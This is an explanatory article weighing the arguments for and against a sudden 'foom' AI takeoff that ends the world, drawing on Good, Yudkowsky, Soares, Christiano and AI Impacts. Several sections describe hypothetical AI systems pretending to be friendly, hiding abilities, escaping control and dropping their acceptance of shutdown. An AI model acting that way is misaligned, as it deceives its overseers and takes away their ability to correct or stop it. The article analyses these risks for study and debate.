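# Fast AI takeoff ("foom"): the arguments for and against a sudden end of the world

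## What a fast takeoff is and what the claim says

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as human experts to superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how long this would take, with estimates ranging from hours to many decades. A fast takeoff is one at the short end of that range. "Foom" is slang for the extreme case, in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody outside can intervene. Some people who expect a foom also expect it to kill everyone on Earth.

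### The self-improvement loop

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century. His argument was at least as much a hope as a warning, because he also believed that human survival depended on building one early.

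Good left it implicit that the design step repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes this explicit. In Ord's account, a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including AI research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The "self" is a little misleading, because the system doesn't have to edit its own files. Ord includes an AI that builds an entirely new successor, and even cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. By that broad definition, RSI is already happening to a small extent. AI has found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and it helps write the code of new AI systems.

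Recursive self-improvement can be explosive or slow, depending on how the length of each round changes. Suppose that each round doubles a system's ability and the first round takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds bring about a thousandfold gain in just under two years. If every round takes a year, the same gain takes ten years. If each round takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements were made first, it takes 1,023 years. All three cases are recursive self-improvement, and Ord uses the term even for gains that quickly fizzle out.

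Good's argument led to a long debate. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, also complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a single system to race ahead of everyone, while Hanson expected growth spread across a whole economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by length and, as the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* explain, treated their speed as the effort going into making a system smarter divided by how hard it is to improve. In 2018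 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson with *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay arguing that very powerful AI would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), there are now start-ups dedicated to recursive self-improvement, one of them named Recursive, and the large AI companies take the prospect seriously too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

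### Fast, hard and sharp

Part of the disagreement is over what "fast takeoff" means. It can refer to how long the takeoff lasts, whether capability jumps above its earlier trend, or whether the entire takeoff happens inside one project. A takeoff can be fast in one of these senses without being fast in the others.

A *fast* takeoff is short in calendar time. A *sharp* takeoff breaks abruptly from the previous trend, however long it lasts. A *hard* takeoff, or foom, is so quick and so concentrated in one system or project that outsiders cannot intervene. A takeoff can be fast without being sharp. The blog essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden jumps in height. A takeoff can also be fast without being hard, if thousands of firms trade improvements with one another and the entire economy accelerates together. Yudkowsky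 summarised Hanson's expectation in roughly this way in 2008, while warning that the summary might be wrong.

Few writers keep to these distinctions. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats speed, continuity and concentration separately, but notes that people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably, and often do the same with "fast" and "discontinuous".

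Even duration alone causes trouble. Bostrom's scale, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, takes to be in line with common usage, has three grades:

- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

The forum LessWrong, where much of the debate took place, applies "hard" to takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to months. CeSIA's chapter uses "slow" for months or years, which Bostrom calls "moderate". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify limits on AI development, models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, which is "slow" on CeSIA's scale and "moderate" on Bostrom's.

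Definitions of takeoff also differ in where they start. Bostrom measures from human-level AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures from when a model can automate machine-learning engineering to when a model surpasses human scientists in every domain. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), started much earlier, measuring from when AI could easily take over a fifth of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could take over all of them. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that this would take under three years and about a 10% chance that it would take under three months, but stressed that the numbers were not robust. They are also not comparable with a forecast on Bostrom's scale, since much of Davidson's interval may be over before Bostrom's begins.

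Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output rather than the vague phrase "human-level". A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or roughly 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years means about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in recorded history. It is slow only in that the world passes through an intermediate stage, which gives people those four years to notice. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. In every later acceleration, the longer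 doubling came first. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

People could check this test, but it measures the economy, which can lag behind the laboratory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that Bostrom's definition and Christiano's diverge if capability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that smooth progress in AI can also count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Suppose the non-AI part of an economy stays at 100 units while the AI part quadruples every year. When AI output reaches 50, the total is 150. A year later AI output is 200 and the total is 300, so the economy has doubled in one year. Four years before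 that doubling began, AI output was about 0.2 and the total was 100.2. No four-year doubling came first, so the test classes this takeoff as fast even though AI output followed the same exponential curve throughout.

The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts the best-known positions by what their holders expect to happen. It also covers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eric Drexler. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, has several scenarios in mind, and the table shows only the outline they share. Drexler, an engineer, expects a large collection of AI services where others expect a single agent.

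| Scenario | Has AI changed the world greatly beforehand? | Intelligence explosion? | Does one project suddenly pull far ahead? | Can one project end up dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion. They disagree about what the world looks like just before it, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to act on warning signs. Kokotajlo's row differs from the others because one project becomes dominant without a sudden leap. A project that starts slightly ahead could do this by turning a small lead into a large one.

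### The claim in five steps

The claim that a fast takeoff will suddenly end the world is a chain of separate claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

1. AI systems take over AI research, so that progress no longer waits for human researchers.
2. Progress then explodes, and years of advances arrive in months or less.
3. One system or project gets far ahead of all the others.
4. That system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
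5. It can turn its ability into physical destruction before anyone stops it.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a hard takeoff, which is not lethal in itself. If the leading system did what its makers wanted, it might cure most diseases or help them establish a dictatorship, depending on who they were. Good's condition that the machine be docile is an early form of step 4. Step 5 concerns the physical world, where factories and laboratories need time to operate however quickly the system thinks.

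Bostrom's takeover story is similar. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes, summarizes it as follows. Researchers build an AI that gets better at helping to improve itself, until it is the main contributor to its own improvement. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to, before it acts openly. The secret phase makes step 5 less demanding than it first appears, because the destruction need not be instantaneous if nobody knows there is anything to stop.

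How likely is the whole chain? Someone who finds each step fairly plausible, at 70%, might expect the conclusion to be fairly plausible as well. If the steps are independent, it is not:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.17$$

If each of five steps has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. At 90% each it is 59%, and at 50% each it is only 3%. Moderate disagreements about individual steps therefore become large disagreements about how likely the end of the world is, which partly explains why informed people give such different figures.

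The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. People who estimate the steps one at a time tend to forget this, and these steps probably depend on one another. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make step 3 depend on step 2. It could also speed up capabilities relative to safety research, which would make step 4 depend on step 2 as well.

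Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In one kind, intelligence is easy to improve and hard to control, and each step has a 95% chance. In the other, each step has a 45% chance. Averaged over the two, every step still has a 70% chance, but the probability of the whole chain rises to about 40%, because in the first kind of world the steps usually all happen. Dependence can also lower the total. If AI taking over AI research frightened governments into imposing speed limits or pauses, step 1 would make step 2 less likely. Without any information about how the steps are linked, a 70% chance for each is compatible with any total from zero to 70%.

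The result also depends on how the story is divided into steps. If we divide the same story into ten steps and still give each one a 70% probability, the probability of the whole story falls to under 3%, though nothing about the world has changed.

The 17% would be the probability of this particular story, not of the catastrophe, which could also happen without every step. Several misaligned systems might together do what no single one could. Control might also fail gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that losing control of AI requires no abrupt jump, since smooth development can also outrun the safeguards. If such routes had a 10% chance in the cases where the five-step story fails, the total would rise from 17% to about 25%. The same paper also argues that even a substantial acceleration of AI research would not by itself establish a path to extinction, so most of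 the claim would still need to be argued even with evidence for steps 1 and 2.

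## The case for a sudden takeoff that kills everyone

The best-known defenders of the whole five-step claim are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their case has two parts. Yudkowsky first argued that a self-improving AI would probably improve explosively. About a decade later, he and Soares argued that people would lose control of a superintelligence however quickly or slowly it arrived.

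### Intelligence spent on more intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took up Good's argument and asked how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" would be. An AI reinvests when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, whether by running on more or faster computers or by improving its own algorithms. The returns depend on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

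He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

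Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. If *k* is below 1, each gain leads to too little further gain, and self-improvement fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI grows as the world economy does, faster than today but slowly enough to give people some chance to react. He understood Hanson's position in roughly this way. If *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

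An AI trying to improve as fast as possible would choose the improvements it could make and repeat most quickly. Yudkowsky compared an investment that multiplies ability a hundredfold in a year with one that adds 0.1% in an hour. Repeated every hour for a year, the smaller gain compounds to a factor of about 6,300. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its own software or rent more computers instead of waiting years for new chip factories. He wrote that reaching superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

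### Researchers who never got any smarter

Yudkowsky expects *k* to be large, even though the world economy has grown at a fairly steady pace for a long time, because people with essentially the same brains produced all of that growth. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to make the equivalent improvements to itself.

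He used computer chips as an example. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months while engineers think at a constant speed. Now suppose that the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, but the engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that takes 4.5:

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

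On paper, speed becomes infinite after three years. Yudkowsky did not believe this literally, since physical limits would intervene, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He concluded that a trend produced by researchers who work at a fixed speed should bend upward once the researchers themselves speed up. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he estimated that thought could run a million times faster without any exotic kind of computer. At that rate, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death would pass in about 21 hours.

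Hanson objected to this way of reasoning and preferred what psychologists call the outside view, in which a forecaster looks at how similar events went in the past and distrusts detailed stories about why this one is different. Nobody has measured "returns on cognition", and Hanson thought such untested concepts were least trustworthy when applied to a distant future. He too expected growth to speed up greatly, with the economy doubling in months or less, but he thought this would come from cheap copies of human-level minds. Yudkowsky thought that using computing power to make more minds was less valuable than using it to make them faster or larger, and far less valuable than using it to design better ones. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work.

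Yudkowsky also conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. His argument gives a good reason to expect progress to speed up when machines do the research, but it can't rule out that the remaining improvements will become harder to find just as quickly. The growth models discussed later are attempts to work out which effect is stronger.

### The evidence from human evolution

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and a fairly small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in power. Humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Yet the human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, although it is about four times the size and has a larger prefrontal cortex.

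Yudkowsky argued that the fossil record shows no sign of diminishing returns. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He admitted this measure is loose because the named species are arbitrary markers.

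A more careful version of the argument concerns energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which adds to the risk of starvation when food is scarce. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking had little value, natural selection should have favoured a smaller brain to save energy. But brains grew over human evolution. Yudkowsky concluded that better mental "software" had made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

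Natural selection achieved this even though it is a very poor way to design things. By the standard formulas that Yudkowsky cited, a new mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of half a million. A programmer can write a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yudkowsky reasoned that if natural selection could raise intelligence steadily, an AI clever enough to take over the work should do it faster and faster. An AI below that level would get stuck, so he expected most self-improving systems either to stall or to take off. People and AI now improve AI together, which does not test this prediction because it covers only systems that work without outside help.

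The main reply to the evolution argument, which Christiano made in *Takeoff Speeds*, is that natural selection was not optimising for general intelligence. Selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and for most of history an aptitude for science and technology did not help. When it began to help, many easy gains were still available, and our ancestors made them in quick succession. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for useful general ability. They should make each easy gain as it comes within reach, leaving no backlog to produce a jump.

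Yudkowsky considered a related objection in 2013. He agreed that selection on intelligence had probably intensified among our ancestors, and thought this might explain why the growth in their brain size seems to have accelerated. But evolution has to build in sequence, because a gene that helps only in the presence of another cannot spread until the other is common. A few hundred thousand generations leave little time for a deep redesign, and human brains do look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. He argued that a shallow change was therefore enough to produce a vast gain in power, whatever caused it. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows which changes made the difference in humans. AI researchers might therefore supply a missing piece, such as good long-term memory, without knowing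 beforehand how large the effect would be.

This counter-reply makes it believable that a small change could have a huge effect, but it does not show that thousands of well-funded researchers looking for such a change would miss it until it arrived all at once. Fossils aren't evidence either way, because nothing comparable to those researchers was searching during human evolution.

Another explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that language lets people accumulate knowledge over generations. If so, the gain may have been a one-time event, and AI systems trained on human writing already have much of it. Yudkowsky replied that humans may be barely across this threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill from one system to another, or make thousands of copies of its best researcher. He doubted that a species as young as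 ours had already passed every important threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares have since conceded in the supplement that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some of both from the start.

Size alone is a weak candidate for the missing piece. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, by analogy with brains, that a model three or four times larger might be enough, but they also allow that it may take a new design and a decade of research. They note that OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion adjustable values in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, roughly a thousandfold increase in four years. The models became far more useful, but no fourfold increase in that period set one model apart from the rest the way humans are set apart from other apes.

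### Spare hardware and a runaway leader

A software breakthrough would have a larger immediate effect if there were already plenty of computers to run it on. Researchers call this a hardware overhang, meaning that existing machines could run much more capable AI than anyone yet knows how to write. Once somebody found the better algorithm, AI would improve without waiting for more computers to be built.

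Yudkowsky pointed out that hardware and algorithms also increase each other's value. Paying $1 million for a 1% improvement is a terrible deal for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, a small improvement in an algorithm is worth more when the algorithm runs on more machines. He feared that an incautious group, excited by early results, might run a system on a hundred thousand times as much computing power and push *k* from below 1 to above 1. He saw very little way to quantify that risk.

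One objection is that the first such AI may already be using a large share of the world's available computers, leaving little spare hardware to expand onto. Yudkowsky thought this plausible, but suggested that an AI that needs so much hardware probably has inefficient algorithms, and so has more to gain from improving them. He said he was generally uncertain on the point, and it remains one of the weaker parts of the argument.

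None of this explains why one project should leave all the others behind. Countries do not usually pull away from one another for good, because knowledge crosses borders. China grew faster than Australia partly by importing what others had already discovered. But Yudkowsky argued that humans left chimpanzees behind because useful human genes never reached them. He thought that AI projects might resemble separate species if they kept their methods secret or built systems too different to share improvements. If growth were also fast enough, a lead of seven days might be decisive. He leaned toward this outcome but gave Hanson some credit. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code, which persuaded him that a world of many AIs improving together was "not completely unthinkable".

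### The sharp left turn

Whether a hard takeoff kills anyone depends on the AI's goals, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic about those goals for three reasons. He argues that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that human values are too complicated to convey in a simple instruction. He also argues that nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more energy, matter and intelligence, so an AI could kill people without hostility, because it had other uses for what they need to live.

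In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that training AI systems to behave well would not prevent this, because the training would stop working when it mattered most. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to extend far beyond the tasks it trained on, until it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate training in each. The good behaviour it also learned in training, he argues, will not extend with those abilities. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

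Human evolution is again the model. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes by giving them appetites for food and sex, which served that purpose well enough in the conditions of the time. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept these appetites but did not make reproduction their overriding goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

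Soares argues that an AI's abilities should generalise to new situations better than its good behaviour. Sound reasoning is much the same everywhere, so many different training tasks push a system toward it, just as correcting different arithmetic errors leads to the same rules. Nothing similar pushes a system toward its makers' goals, because good planning can serve any goal. Some goals even become harder to instil as planning improves. For example, an AI trained into the habit of accepting shutdown may drop it once it works out that it can achieve almost nothing while switched off.

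He imagines a company that trains its AI in video games and on moral dilemmas. The AI answers the moral questions correctly and lets designated characters remove it from the game, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the left turn, the AI's skills carry over to the real world, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

The sharp left turn differs from foom in that it makes a takeoff sharp, but not necessarily fast or hard. Soares says it does not depend on recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

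Others have argued the reverse, that good behaviour generalizes farther than ability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, presents both cases and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people would supervise the AI. The review is nonetheless mostly pessimistic. A commenter on Soares's post noted that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas designers can build an AI that learns facts about the world separately from its goals and then plans using both. The commenter expected this to help good behaviour carry over, though not nearly enough to solve the problem.

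It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Correct answers to moral questions do not reassure Soares, because he expects an AI to give them before the turn anyway. He says that a real technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without turning, but he could not specify those levels in advance. He acknowledges that sceptics are therefore likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to judge the theory, because years of well-behaved AI would neither support nor refute it.

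### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares brought their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They were already very pessimistic by then. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). The book argues roughly that companies cannot choose what AI systems end up pursuing, because they train the systems instead of writing out their goals. It argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals nobody intended and could defeat humanity if people stood in its way.

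The outcome depends largely on whether engineers could find and fix such a flaw in time. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the book's supplement, divides AI development into the periods before and after AI could kill everyone. Engineers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator by making your colleague Bob the pretend dictator of a town and seeing whether he abuses the position. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you would learn little from the test about how he would behave with an army.

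The comparison also shows why an AI might seem harmless until the end. A system that had other goals and understood that its makers could still retrain it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. It would also have a reason to hide any abilities it expected to cause alarm. This is the secret phase of Bostrom's takeover story, and it would make a catastrophe look sudden even if the AI had improved gradually.

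Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tricking an AI into believing it had a chance to take over, to see what it did, would test only systems weak enough to fall for the trick. A stronger system would face real opportunities, which it might have created itself, and its mind might work differently. Researchers would need a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and they could not test that theory fully beforehand. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers on Earth can only approximate the real conditions. But rocket scientists have a precise theory to work from, which AI companies lack.

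Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) extended this argument in 2026 with new examples, mostly of safeguards that failed. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. A system for correcting mistakes can't correct one that disables the system itself. The same would apply to an AI's off switch, or to its willingness to accept retraining.

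Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, examines a version of the idea in which the critical try comes when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning a lead large enough to overcome everyone else. He adds "if there is one". This critical try would never come if people kept enough control to stop AI from gaining such an advantage.

Critics also dispute how much researchers can learn beforehand. Christiano expects experiments on weaker systems to teach them a great deal about alignment. For example, weak systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky claims that early experiments will not teach researchers enough. His examples show that careful engineers sometimes fail on the first attempt, but other spacecraft have landed on Mars, so the examples cannot settle how much early experiments will teach.

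### Whether it has to be sudden

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a rapid takeoff through self-improvement is "decently likely", but that their book's argument doesn't depend on one. It requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They expect much the same outcome however long that takes.

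The book's title assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so the argument needs only the last two steps of the five-step chain, that the resulting AI, or group of AIs, is misaligned and that it can defeat humanity. At the illustrative 70% per step, the probability is 49% for these two steps, compared with 17% for all five. Yudkowsky and Soares would give both steps much higher probabilities. To refute the book, a critic who shows that foom is unlikely would still have to show that people could control a superintelligence that arrived slowly.

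*Irretrievability* uses the fall of France in 1940 to argue that gradual change may not give people time to correct their mistakes. The French had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along their border, to hold off a German attack while they moved their army into place. They left gaps at the forested Ardennes, which they expected to delay an invader for at least three days and probably a week. German troops came through faster. Their advance was continuous, one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences before it lost the war.

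Speed still matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because it determines how much warning people get. They write that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to travel the rest of the way. If AI might advance just as suddenly, waiting until it matches people at every task could leave almost no time to respond, so they want governments to stop its development well before then.

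## The case for a takeoff that is fast but has no jump

Many researchers expect AI to overtake people within a few years but don't expect a foom. They think progress will speed up over months or years, with no single system suddenly going from unimpressive to unstoppable. Paul Christiano has been the best-known defender of this view since he wrote *Takeoff Speeds* in 2018. He does not find it reassuring, and in November 2026 he said that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

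### Slightly worse versions come first

Christiano argues that for almost anything worth building, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying, someone will get the worse version working before anyone builds the better one, and if it is nearly as good, people will use it. An AI that is mediocre at AI research should therefore come first, followed by one that is good at it and then one that is excellent.

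Suppose some future AI could make research go 100 times as fast as humans alone. It would cause a sudden jump only if research were still going at roughly human speed just before it arrived. But a system that doubled the speed of research would already be very valuable, so companies would have built one, and then one that tripled it, and so on. The 100-fold system might replace one that already made research 70 times as fast, in which case research would have become extremely fast without a sudden jump.

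The argument depends on many capable people looking for the same thing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it sets one up, but only a company unusually indifferent to profit would have passed up such a gain. Yudkowsky thinks such oversights are common in the real world, and cites the failure to prepare for Covid-19. If he is right, one AI project could find an important idea that all its rivals had missed.

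Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be bewildering, because governments would face superintelligence while world output was doubling in four years. In Tom Davidson's model, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes it, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year after AI can do every human job.

Christiano was never certain that the four-year doubling would come first. A later comment, apparently his, on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability is for takeoffs close to the line between slow and fast, and the chance of a truly abrupt jump is below 10%. According to the comment, that line is roughly where AI output triples every year in a simple model of the economy.

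Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected the arguments for sudden progress at the same time as Christiano, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018). She found none of them very compelling, but suspected she had missed something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

### Ten jumps in the history of technology

If slightly worse versions usually come first, sudden leaps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. It extended each trend forward as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured how far new records beat the trend, in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record that had been rising by a metre a year suddenly rose by 100 metres, the jump was worth 100 years.

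*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 63 events that produced a jump worth ten or more years of progress in some trend, but in most cases the earlier data were too erratic for the jump to mean much. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large (worth at least a century of progress) and robust (clearly a break from the earlier trend).

| Event | Record it broke | Size of the change |
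|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | From about 13 metres to 62.5 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Fastest short message across the Atlantic | From over a week to hours or less |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Much faster than the first cable, which had failed after about a month |
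| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Fastest Atlantic crossing | About four times the speed of the best liners |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Far beyond the earlier trend |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | From about 1 mile to 25 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT | From about 2 times to about 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Fastest delivery of a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from 14 hours |
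| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | From about 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90 |

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, is not on the list, although AI Impacts examined it.

Several of the ten mattered much less than their size suggests. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but its payload was small and its aim was poor. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds. It is easier to break a record by a huge margin if the builder is willing to sacrifice everything else, but a company that wants a useful product is not.

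The results only moderately favour Christiano. AI Impacts chose cases that looked as if they might contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. But nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles are among the ten, and they changed the world. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the classification took a lot of judgment.

### What a smooth curve can hide

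Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano in writing in 2021, replies to arguments from smooth trends that a smooth curve in one measure can hide a jump in the thing that matters. In Fermi's reactor, *k* rose gradually as the team enlarged the pile, but the outcome changed completely once *k* passed 1. Similarly, a language model may get slightly better at predicting text every month, and nobody can tell from the scores when it will become able to run a research project by itself.

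The first transatlantic flight fits Yudkowsky's description. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for 16 years. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. It couldn't, so aeroplanes did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were far faster than any ship, and the record jumped.

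But that jump was foreseeable. Grace points out that people could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles by watching rockets improve, because a missile can't cross an ocean unless it travels extremely fast. They would have needed to track the right measure and know where the threshold was. For aeroplanes the threshold was the width of the Atlantic, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

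Whether something is a jump also depends on the trend one expected. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. If AI speeds up its own development, the trend to compare it with may also be faster than exponential. A forecaster who expected such a trend would call the takeoff "continuous", while one who expected an exponential would call it a "jump", but both would have equally little time to react.

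Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for an important jump. Grace lists four features that may explain it: they used a newly discovered physical phenomenon, they had enormous funding, it was already worth pursuing them on a huge scale by the time people understood that they were possible, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. AI has the funding and may have a similar threshold. The third feature doesn't apply, since companies have been working toward human-level AI for years. The main disagreement is over whether AI involves a new phenomenon. A jump is plausible if general intelligence differs in kind from what today's models do, as fission differed from chemical explosives. Otherwise, Christiano's argument against a jump holds.

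### Software, chip technology and chip production

Feedback loops could speed up AI progress without a jump. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three, which differ in how long each cycle takes.

- **Software.** AI improves the algorithms, data and code that go into the next AI. Nobody has to build anything physical, so a round may take weeks or months.
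- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which run more AI. Manufacturers have to test each design and adapt their production lines, so this is slower.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the machines and power plants that they need. This probably takes years.

A software intelligence explosion, which uses only the software loop, would probably come first and could then set off the others. Better software makes AI a better chip designer, better chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. Profits pay for new factories, which AI-directed robots help to build. Even if software progress slowed as the easy improvements ran out, the extra chips could speed it up again.

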